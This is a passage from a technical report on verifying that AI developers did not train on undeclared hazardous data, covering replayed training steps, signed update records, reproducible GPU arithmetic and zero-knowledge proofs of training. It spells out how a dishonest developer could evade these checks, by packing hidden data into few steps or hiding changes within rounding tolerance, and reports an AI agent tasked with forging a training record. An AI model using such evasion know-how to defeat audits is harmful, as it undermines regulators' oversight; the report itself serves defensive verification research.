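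*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) checks random segments instead of the largest moves. The trainer commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle root after each pass through the data, and the verifier re-runs ten segments of 50 steps each. By the spot-check formula used earlier for documents, a run in which a tenth of the segments are fake should pass at most about 35% of the time. In the paper's experiments, 31% to 49% of such runs passed. Re-running 29 segments should reduce the pass rate to 5%.

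The chance of detecting a single altered segment was only 1.5% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot fake runs from statistics the trainer reported about each step, such as the size of the update. This worked hardly better than guessing, because the forger could copy the statistics from genuine training.

These results come from models with at most 500,000 weights. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model. The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues expect re-running to expose training on data outside the declared dataset, but they tested this only by corrupting labels and images in the declared data.

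The paper also describes a gap in its protocol. The protocol doesn't require the checkpoints to form one continuous chain that ends in the submitted model, so a trainer could hand over the transcript of one run and the weights from another. To close the gap, the verifier would need only hashes to check that the end of each segment matches the start of the next and that the last checkpoint is the submitted model.

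### Using the method on a commercial model

In the version that Choi and colleagues tested, the verifier receives the training data, weights and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. They suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer would give the verifier only hashes, and load the full data and weights onto the cluster when the checks need them.

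The checkpoint files would be large. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes, and 1,000 take 810 terabytes. To re-run a segment, the verifier also needs the running averages that most training programs keep for each weight, which can take more space than the weights. Developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes, but they may not keep them all.

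The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. This could be a serious obstacle if the developer trained on chips it designed itself or on a cluster no regulator could afford. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could re-run a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter segments, and the two would repeat this until the remaining piece was small enough for the verifier to check.

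Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem. Here, a language model generates answers, and the training program adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The developer can't compute a seed from the data at the start because the model hasn't generated the data yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this limitation and calls for research on how to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset. If the data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch before training on it, but this doesn't work when the data depends on the model's latest weights.

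Pretraining data is usually available in advance, so a developer could apply the method to pretraining, when hazard filtering takes place. A verifier would still need another way to check later stages, when the developer could teach the model what the filter had removed.

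## Can replaying a sample of training steps rule out undeclared data?

Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps leave a lot of room for undeclared data. In the running example, the model trains on 10 million documents between checkpoints, and rounding errors may mask the effect of a hundred hazardous ones.

The developer could instead record every update. Each record fixes the batch and the weights before and after the step. The weights after one step must match the weights before the next, so an extra update between two recorded steps would break the chain. The developer can still lie about what happened inside a step, but the verifier can test this by having that step repeated. Rounding errors don't build up over a single step, and a hazardous document is one of 10,000 documents instead of one of 10 million.

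Full copies of the weights would take far too much space. A million copies of a model with 405 billion weights, at 810 gigabytes each, would fill 810,000 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the latest 100, which takes 81 terabytes. *Training Witnesses* replaces the copies with short fingerprints.

### A record of every update

The system adds a recording program to the developer's training machines. Before training, the verifier receives the starting weights and the starting optimiser state, which is the set of running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. The recording program writes an opening record with a hash of both and a hash of the update function, the code that turns old weights and a batch into new weights. For each step, it then does the following:

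1. It records a hash of the batch, a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the optimiser state.
2. After the training program has updated the weights, it records the new fingerprint and the new hash.
3. It hashes these records together with secret material to get a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it checks the step.
4. To check a step, it restores the old state and repeats the update with the recorded batch and function. It compares the fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
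5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and moves on to a new signing key.

The developer has to commit to the result of a step before anyone knows whether the program will check it. The verifier reads the chain, checks the signatures and the links between records, and confirms that the released weights match a fingerprint in the chain, without repeating any training.

The fingerprint comes from a projection, which multiplies each row of weights by a fixed matrix to get a shorter row. Suppose a row has two weights, w1 and w2, and the projection gives 0.6·w1 + 0.8·w2. Changing only one weight always changes the result, so a cheat would have to alter both to keep it the same, for example by adding 0.8 to w1 and subtracting 0.6 from w2. In general, if the projection reduces each row to l numbers, a change to a row that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at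 least l + 1 of its weights.

The update function could also hide undeclared data, because its code might read a secret folder or contain the hazardous documents itself. The recording program therefore takes the compiled version of the function, which can use only the weights, the optimiser state and the batch as inputs. It also measures the compiled function's size to check for embedded documents.

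### What the tests measured

The researchers trained models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights and checked 1% of the steps. For the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead was lowest when the GPUs spent time waiting for each other, because the recording program could copy data in the meantime. Leading developers use far larger clusters, such as the 16,384 GPUs on which Meta trained its model with 405 billion weights.

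The researchers tested detection by adding, removing or substituting sequences of training text. The system detected all three changes almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. The memorisation test by Choi and colleagues did poorly on added text, as in the earlier experiments. But the researchers spread their changes evenly over the run, so each attack affected many steps. A developer that concentrated its hidden data in a few steps would be more likely to avoid detection.

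They also tried to defeat the fingerprint directly by adjusting a model with 100 million weights to change its answers on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same. Every altered model they reported still had a detectably different fingerprint.

### The odds of checking the right step

Suppose the system checks each step with probability p, and k steps are false. If a check always exposes a false step, the chance of missing all of them is

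(1 − p)^k.

If the system replays each training step independently with probability p = 1%, it misses all the false steps about 90% of the time when there are ten (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) and about 5% of the time when there are 300.

If the developer in the running example scatters its 100,000 hazardous documents at random, about 95,000 steps contain at least one, and the checks are almost certain to include one of those steps. If it packs the documents into ten steps, the checks have a 90% chance of missing all ten. The filtered model that regained its missing knowledge needed at most 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which would fill 31 steps of 10 million tokens each. The checks would miss all 31 steps 73% of the time.

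Smaller batches help the verifier because the same text takes up more steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed for this kind of audit and trained on about 4.7 million tokens per step for most of the run. At that size, 305 million tokens would fill 65 steps, and the chance that the sample misses all of them would fall to 52%.

The developer can also check more steps. Repeating a step takes about as much computing as the original step, so the cost rises in proportion. For a training run that costs $100 million:

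| Steps checked | Cost of repeating them | Chance of missing 10 false steps | Chance of missing 31 | Chance of missing 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | 90% | 73% | 5% |
| 5% | $5 million | 60% | 20% | almost zero |
| 10% | $10 million | 35% | 4% | almost zero |
| 26% | $26 million | 5% | almost zero | almost zero |

These figures exclude the time needed to load the old optimiser state back into GPU memory. Even a 10% chance of detection could deter a company that faces a heavy penalty, but it would probably not deter a rival state.

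A dishonest developer may need only one step instead of ten. Each record covers everything that happens between two fingerprints, so the developer could run hours of hidden training in that interval and report the result as one update. That update would have a 99% chance of not being checked. A verifier that receives the records live might notice the pause, but the developer could prepare the change to the weights in advance. The recording program could make this harder by measuring how much each update changes the weights and always checking the largest changes, as in proof-of-learning. The developer would then probably have to spread the hidden training over many ordinary-looking steps.

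The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false step, which the proof in *Training Witnesses* does not fully guarantee. Hidden data normally changes the optimiser state, which the check compares in full. But if the developer changes only the weights, in a way that the projection can't detect, the check relies on the one randomly chosen weight. With a projection that keeps 20 numbers per row, the proof guarantees only that such a change affects at least 21 weights. If only 21 of two billion weights changed, a single random pick would almost never land on one of them. It may be impossible to teach a model anything useful by changing so few weights, but the proof doesn't show that.

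### Conditions for trusting the record

*Training Witnesses* makes no claim about what the starting weights already contain. A developer could start with weights already trained on hazardous papers and then record a flawless run. For pretraining, the verifier could rule this out by requiring random starting weights generated from a seed the developer can't choose freely, such as the one Choi and colleagues compute from the dataset.

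The verifier also has to trust the part of the recording program that signs the records and carries out the checks. This part runs on the developer's machines, where the developer controls the memory, storage and training code. The researchers scramble its code to make the signing keys hard to extract, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. A developer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened.

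To test this protection, the researchers gave an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass verification. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the protection would stop a company or state with skilled engineers and months to spare, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not do a full professional security audit. They say a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly, could replace the scrambled code, but they chose scrambled code for speed.

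A verifier that has the training data can confirm that the run used exactly that data. If it has only the record and the released weights, it can still use the fingerprints of short passages described earlier to search for texts it already holds. A regulator could check for known hazardous papers this way, but it couldn't tell whether the rest of the training text would pass the declared filter.

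To rule out undeclared data, the developer would have to link the record to the dataset whose filter result it proved. The recording program could require an inclusion proof for every document before accepting a batch. With 10,000 documents per step and about 35 hashes per proof, this would add about 350,000 short hashes per step, which is very little computation compared with the training step itself.

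### Why a repeated step may give a different result

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of additions can change the result. In a common format with about seven digits, adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10⁸ from itself first and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, which can finish in a different order from run to run.

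The recording program repeats a training step on the machine that performed it. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the program can check that the optimiser state matches exactly, and one undeclared document in a batch of 10,000 should cause a mismatch. An outside verifier with different chips would normally have to accept small numerical differences.

Even a small tolerance can hide the effect of undeclared data. Suppose the verifier accepts a weight that is off by one part in 100,000. If a step normally changes the weight by one part in 10,000, and a hazardous document causes 1% of that change, the document's effect is one part in a million, a tenth of what the verifier allows. Small deviations can also add up. A developer that pushed a weight in the same direction by the full tolerance at every step could double it within 100,000 steps without failing a check.

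### Matching results on different GPUs

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that lets an auditor with a different type of GPU get exactly the same weights as the trainer. The trainer and auditor both calculate with more digits than the final model needs, and round after each operation. Differences between the GPUs usually affect only the last digits, so rounding removes them.

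Rounding can still leave the trainer and auditor with different results when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions.

The researchers tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

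The log's size is a serious obstacle for large runs. For GPT-2, the log took about 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, even after compression. At that rate, a log for the 10 trillion tokens in the running example would fill about 350,000 terabytes, and a larger model would need more. Most of this storage is wasted, because the auditor used only about 20 of the logged decisions per step. But Srivastava and colleagues had no reliable way to predict which decisions would matter.

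If n results lie close enough to a rounding boundary, a dishonest trainer can choose which way to log each rounding, and so pick from 2^n slightly different models. All of these models come from the declared data, and the researchers found that they differed less from one another than models trained on the same data in different orders. The researchers therefore think it unlikely that a trainer could plant a chosen behaviour this way, but they leave the question open.

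They call their approach "optimistic" because the trainer doesn't have to prove anything unless somebody objects. An auditor who suspects cheating repeats the whole run, and both sides build a Merkle tree over hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. With a million checkpoints, finding the first one that differs takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the disputed part of the run to see who is right. Gensyn, which trained OPEN-1B, has a protocol called Verde that narrows a dispute to a single operation within a step.

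Repeating the whole training run and checking for an exact match can rule out undeclared data, because one extra document would change the final hash. This requires an honest auditor with the starting weights, all the data and enough money to train the model again.

### The price of reproducible training

Developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable, such as tracing the cause of a sudden jump in the loss. Qiang and colleagues say repeatable training is becoming standard in the industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large models, describes software that produces identical results throughout training "with minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure for that overhead.

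Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went to attention during the backward pass, the stage that calculates how each weight should change. Qiang and colleagues found that fixing the order of additions in this part of the backward pass could cut speed by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work to make it up to 1.28 times as fast.

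Making training exactly repeatable may slow it more for very large models. Developers often split each layer of these models across several GPUs, which then have to add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found in tests that the available ways to keep the order of these additions fixed reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. They expect little effect on total training time in most cases, because the GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested this on a full run.

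Higher published overheads are often for running a finished model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an overhead of about 61.5% for a method published in 2025, which other engineers later reduced to about 34%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports an overhead of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone.

All these methods make a calculation repeatable on the same kind of hardware, but getting identical results on different hardware is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results for the main layers of a finished model on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but describes getting identical results on different manufacturers' chips as an open problem.

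Donaghy and colleagues solved that problem for training. Anyone can repeat a training step of their 1.61-billion-weight model on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. Their software adds numbers in the same order everywhere and calculates each random number from its position in a sequence. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do. However, training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, not counting the time spent hashing the weights at every step.

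They published all the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and invited volunteers to share the work of checking. At the speed they measured, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, so a volunteer who might have to repeat up to 100 steps from the nearest checkpoint could need about a day. If volunteers covered every step, no undeclared document could remain hidden, but this works only if the developer is willing to publish its data.

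Exact matching can also produce false alarms. Chips occasionally make calculation errors without reporting them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing these errors from cheating as an open problem. If a verifier excused one mismatch in every 100,000 steps as a hardware fault, a developer could hide ten false steps in a million. The verifier could instead require the developer to resume training from the last correct step after any mismatch. An honest developer would lose some time, and a dishonest one would also lose whatever the model had learned from the hidden data since that step.

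## Can zero-knowledge proofs cover the training run itself?

Replay can completely rule out undeclared data only if someone with the data and the weights repeats every training step. A zero-knowledge proof of training would spare the verifier this work. The developer would prove that each update followed from the declared data, and the verifier would check a short proof without seeing the documents. A proof that covered every step would rule out undeclared data. The obstacle is the computation needed to produce such a proof.

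### One training step as a statement

For each step, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights and optimiser state before the step, and another to their values afterwards. It then proves that it knows a batch of documents from the dataset with root R, and that the declared training procedure turns the old values into the new ones when it runs on that batch. The documents, weights and optimiser state stay secret. The proof has to cover the whole procedure:

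1. In the forward pass, the program represents the text as a table of numbers, X, and multiplies it by a layer's weights, W, to get Y = XW. It applies a nonlinear function, passes the result to the next layer, and finally computes the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the program calculates gradients, which show how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly. If G is the gradient for Y, the gradient for the weights is XᵀG and the gradient for X is GWᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.
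3. The optimiser updates each weight w using its gradient g. The common optimiser Adam keeps running averages a of g and v of g². Leaving out a correction for early steps, the new weight is w − η·a/(√v + ε), where η sets the size of the update and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, so a proof of training has to cover about three times as many products as a proof of a model's output.

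As with a classifier, the developer has to convert every value to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123. Rounding does more harm in training than in scoring documents, because updates can be far smaller than the weights. At this scale, an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. A larger scale avoids this but requires larger tables for nonlinear functions.

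For those functions, Liang and colleagues check all the lookups in a public table at once. They combine each pair of input and output into one number, s = input + r·output, using a random r, and do the same for each row of the table to get t. They then check that

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ nⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

for a random β, where nⱼ is the number of pairs that match row j. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, except by a very unlikely coincidence. The exponential function in attention would need an enormous table, so they split each exponent into digits, look up each digit in a small table, and multiply the results. This works because e^(x+y) = e^x · e^y.

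The optimiser's square roots are easier to check than to compute. To prove that 3 is the square root of 10, rounded down, the developer only has to show that 3² ≤ 10 < 4².

### A matrix product checked by hand

Sumcheck lets a verifier check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. In this example, arithmetic is modulo 101. X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The developer has committed to all three matrices.

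1. The verifier picks two random numbers, u = 2 and v = 3. It uses them to mix the entries of each table, so that it can check one number instead of four.
2. Mixing the rows of Y with the weights 1 − u = −1 and u = 2 gives (67, 78). Mixing those two numbers with the weights 1 − v = −2 and v = 3 gives 100.
3. The same row weights turn X into (5, 6), and the same column weights turn W into (8, 10). If Y is the correct product, then 5·8 + 6·10 must equal 100, which it does.
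4. To prove this without opening the tables, the developer draws a line through each pair: x(b) = 5 + b and w(b) = 8 + 2b. Their product is g(b) = 2b² + 18b + 40. The developer sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
5. The verifier picks a random b = 4, and the developer opens x(4) = 9 and w(4) = 16 from its commitments. Their product is 144, the same as g(4), so the verifier accepts.

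Suppose the developer had changed the last entry of Y from 50 to 51. The mixture in the second step would be 106, or 5 modulo 101, and the developer would need a false g with g(0) + g(1) = 5. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two of the 101 possible values of b, so a random b would expose the false g at least 98% of the time. With a 255-bit prime, as in Liang and colleagues' system, the chance that a false g escapes detection is negligible. The full zero-knowledge version uses random masks to hide g and the opened values.

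For tables this small, checking the product takes more work than calculating it. But multiplying two 16,384-by-16,384 tables directly takes over 4 trillion multiplications, whereas sumcheck takes 14 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left to sum. The developer still does most of the work, because it has to calculate the real product and process every entry of the committed tables.

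### One proof for a million steps

With a separate proof for each step, the verifier in the running example would have a million proofs to check. Recursion can combine them into one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the developer can prove that it checked the proofs for two neighbouring steps and that the weights after the first step match the weights before the second. Repeatedly combining proofs in pairs leaves a single proof after 20 rounds. The developer can prove many steps at the same time if it has kept the weights from each step or can recreate them.

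The final proof links three public values: the commitment to the starting weights, the dataset's root and the commitment to the finished weights. To prove that the data was filtered, the developer would also have to show that the starting weights came from a random seed it couldn't choose freely, and establish the all-pass statement for the same root. The verifier would then know that every document in the run had passed the declared filter.

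### How far proofs of training have got

Liang and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues (2023) with the first practical proofs of training, but only for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input. For a model with about 1,000 weights, the proof took 10 minutes and the commitment took just over an hour. Kaizen (2024) took nearly 15 minutes per training step to prove the forward and backward passes of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. ZkAudit, the system behind the flower-photograph audit, took about five and a half minutes per step for a smaller image classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite zkDL (2023), which proved training for image models with tens of millions of weights by flattening the whole network into one circuit.

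Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA (2026) proves fine-tuning of a much larger model, with 13 billion weights, in about 250 seconds per step on an A100 GPU. It works only for LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of new weights alongside each large table of original ones. For a layer of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the two tables hold 80,000 weights at width 8, compared with 25 million in the layer itself. The proof can skip the gradients and optimiser updates for the frozen weights. A proof of pretraining can't skip them, because pretraining changes every weight.

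| System | Model | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B (text) | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | about 4 minutes per step |

Proving a million training steps at Kaizen's speed would take 28 years on one machine, for a model 40,000 times smaller than one with 405 billion weights. A short fine-tuning run is more manageable. Proving 1,000 steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take about 70 GPU-hours, or $140 at $2 per GPU-hour.

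*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties such a proof to a policy about the data. Besides the sources and licences mentioned earlier, the commitment covers a set of counters. If a policy allowed at most 5% of examples from a certain source, the proof would show that the counter for that source never went over the limit. The developer can let the verifier recompute which examples went into each batch, or prove that it chose them correctly without revealing them. The reported proving time is 17 to 31 seconds per step with texts of 2,048 tokens. Recursion produces a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

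For a hazard filter, the developer could set the limit for flagged documents to zero, but it would still have to prove that the labels are correct. Proofs of fine-tuning also start from an existing model, so they could show that a developer did not put hazardous knowledge back during a recorded fine-tuning run, but not that the original model lacked it.

### Proving a finished model's score

zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, has "proof of training" in its title but leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser. It proves only what loss a finished model gets on the auditor's texts, so its cost doesn't depend on how long training took.

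Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 41 to 59 seconds for models about a tenth of that size. The auditor needs less than half a second to check the result. To get these times, the researchers measured each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results. For some of the larger models, they estimated part of the time from smaller tests. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

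A regulator could use such a proof to measure a secret model's loss on hazardous papers. An unusually low loss might suggest that the developer had trained on them. But this is membership inference, and the proof doesn't make the inference more reliable; it only guarantees that the developer reported the loss honestly. The proof would be more useful for showing how a model scored on a test of dangerous knowledge, which would be evidence about the filter's effect. In either case, two models trained on different data could get the same result.

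The timings also show roughly how much GPU time a full proof of pretraining would take. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, proving only the forward passes would take about 25,000 GPU-years, the same as the earlier estimate for running a classifier of that size on the whole corpus. Training the model would take roughly 16 years on one A100 running at half its peak speed. Proving the forward passes would therefore take about 1,600 times as much GPU time as training, and proving the backward pass as well might triple that.

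### Proving random samples of real arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a higher estimate by Baker and colleagues (2025), who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design would add only 2% to 10% and could be ready in about 36 months. After the developer has published the opening commitment described earlier, the design works like this:

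1. At every training step, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers in each layer, including its input and output. The developer adds these hashes to a public chain.
2. A device on the network hashes the traffic between the machines, so that the developer can't invent hashes for calculations that never took place.
3. Once the developer can no longer change that part of the chain, the auditor picks a step, a table and some random entries in it.
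4. The developer repeats the relevant calculations and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen entries are correct. The proof shows that the inputs match the recorded hashes and that the arithmetic gives the recorded results.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed. For each multiplication and addition, it splits the numbers into sign, exponent and digits and checks that the GPU rounded correctly, using about 90 constraints. The developer doesn't have to train in whole numbers, but it can't use sumcheck in its usual form because a GPU rounds as it adds. The two sides of the hand-worked check might come out as 100.01 and 99.98 even for an honest developer.

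The proof therefore has to recompute entries one at a time. For a model with 405 billion weights, checking every entry in one training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or 170 years on 1,024 GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead check 4,605 random entries in most tables, which cuts the time per step to about seven hours and the cost per step to $14,000. If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the probability that the sample misses all of them is at most 10⁻²⁰.

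Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving most of the computation unproved. By their figures, proving every entry of every step in a 100,000-step run would cost about three million times as much as training. Their suggested programme has 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only ten proofs of full steps. It would cost about $326,000, or a third of 1% of a $100 million budget.

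This works well against large violations. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks Q random training inputs against the dataset's root, the chance of detection is

1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that doubled its data, and 49 give the same chance if it added 10%. But in the running example, the hidden documents add only 0.001%, so the auditor would need about 460,000 checks.

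The developer could also record a harmless document as the input and continue the calculation with a hazardous one. The false entries would then cover only that document's 1,000 tokens out of 10 million, or 0.01% of the table. A sample of 4,605 entries would include at least one false entry 37% of the time, even if the auditor had picked the right step and the right table.

The developer could further reduce its chance of being caught by concentrating the hidden data in a few steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hardest claims, including some about data filters, to require closer to 500 full-step proofs, or $7 million. If the developer put its hazardous documents into ten of a million steps, 500 proofs of randomly chosen steps would have a 0.5% chance of including one of those ten. Matching the 1% of steps that *Training Witnesses* checks would take 10,000 proofs and cost $140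 million, compared with about $1 million for repeating the steps. The actual cost could be higher, because the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens per calculation, and a step in the running example has almost 4,900 times as many.

A zero-knowledge proof of the training run would take extra computation, but the auditor wouldn't need to see the data or the weights, or rely on scrambled software running on the developer's machines.

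### Parts of the design that could fail

Only part of the 2% to 10% estimate comes from measurements. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the largest part, a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from making training repeatable. A test program that processed the tables in roughly the way the hashing would added 1.6% to 3.3%, which they assume an optimised version would reduce to between 0.5% and 1.5%. Without that improvement, the total would be about 3% to 12%.

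The cost of the proofs is entirely an estimate. The researchers say that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and that one multiplication plus one addition could take 50 to 150 constraints, not the 90 they assumed.

The researchers list 13 open problems and call the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in real floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen's proof covered a small image model. As a first target, they propose a language model with a million weights whose proved gradients match the GPU's exactly. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

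Another unsolved problem is that an auditor can't yet match the traffic recorded by the network device to the developer's tables, because NVIDIA's software for moving data between GPUs has no stable, public format for the bytes it sends. Without that match, every hash in the chain would come from the developer. A modified version of the software or help from NVIDIA could solve this, so it looks more like a difficult engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle.

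For hidden data, the most important problem may be the small deviations that sampling misses. The researchers hope to replace sampling with a version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding errors. This could reduce the computation required by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the tolerance would have to be too small to hide the effect of a hazardous document.

The design also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router chooses a few groups of weights for each token. A proof would also have to cover the router's choices. The researchers expect to add this without starting again, but they have no detailed estimate of the overhead.

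### Cryptographic assumptions

All these proofs are sound only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Merkle trees and STARKs, the family of proof systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, both depend on the security of their hash functions. To make a proof that anyone can check later, a developer usually derives the verifier's random choices from a hash of the earlier messages. The hash function must then also be unpredictable enough that the developer can't steer those choices.

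zkLLMPoT relies on an elliptic curve called BLS12-381. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Given a point P, a computer can easily add P to itself k times to get kP. Finding k from P and kP is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it should be practically impossible.

To commit to a secret number m, the developer picks a random number ρ and publishes C = mP + ρH, where H is a second point. The developer must not know a number k for which H = kP. Suppose it knows that k = 5 and commits to m = 3 with ρ = 4, so that C = 3P + 20P = 23P. It can later claim that m was 13 and ρ was 2, because 13P + 10P is also 23P. A developer that could solve the discrete logarithm problem could therefore commit to one model and give proofs about another.

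Breaking the curve would let a forger deceive the verifier but would not reveal the developer's weights, because every possible m fits C for some ρ. Liang and colleagues calculate a security level of about 127 bits, meaning that a forger would need on the order of 2¹²⁷ operations. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the curve, since the chance of fooling the sumcheck and lookup steps is below 2⁻²⁰⁹.

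### The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which specify algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

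The best public clues come from an advisory the US National Security Agency issued three days earlier. It told operators of sensitive systems to look for certain algorithms, including pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves such as BLS12-381, and most elliptic curves other than two larger ones. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He pointed out that BLS12-381 belongs in this size class despite its name, because the number of points in the group it uses has 255 bits.

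Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the agency's earlier guidance had recommended the larger curve P-384 and RSA, an older system that doesn't use curves. The advisory might have looked much the same without a new attack. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw in Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that also places the weakness in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography.

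A verifier should therefore not rely on zkLLMPoT's current commitments until more is known. Researchers could probably keep its sumcheck and lookup methods and replace its curve-based commitments with hash-based ones, but they would have to measure the costs again. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest, because they are among the developers that might have to prove claims about their data, and they hold unpublished attacks on cryptography that a verifier might use to check those claims.

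Hash functions look safer, though the evidence is indirect. The agency's list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, so the absence of hash functions from it is weak evidence. The assurance about NIST's standards is stronger evidence, because one of them, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. But finding two inputs with the same hash would break a Merkle commitment, while SLH-DSA can remain secure, so the security of SLH-DSA doesn't guarantee that of the commitment. The assurance also doesn't cover Poseidon, the newer hash function that reduces the computation needed for proofs, because it isn't in those standards.

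Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. None of the training proofs discussed here depends on either.

Digital signatures may need replacing sooner than the proofs. Public logs sign the timestamps on dataset roots, and many signing systems use 256-bit elliptic curves. Someone who recovered a log's key could sign a false timestamp for a dataset that the developer assembled after training. Logs can switch to ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum signature standard, but switching doesn't protect timestamps they have already signed. A developer with existing commitments should have several independent parties record the old roots again now, before anyone can forge an earlier date.

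## What can chips and data-centre monitors attest about training?

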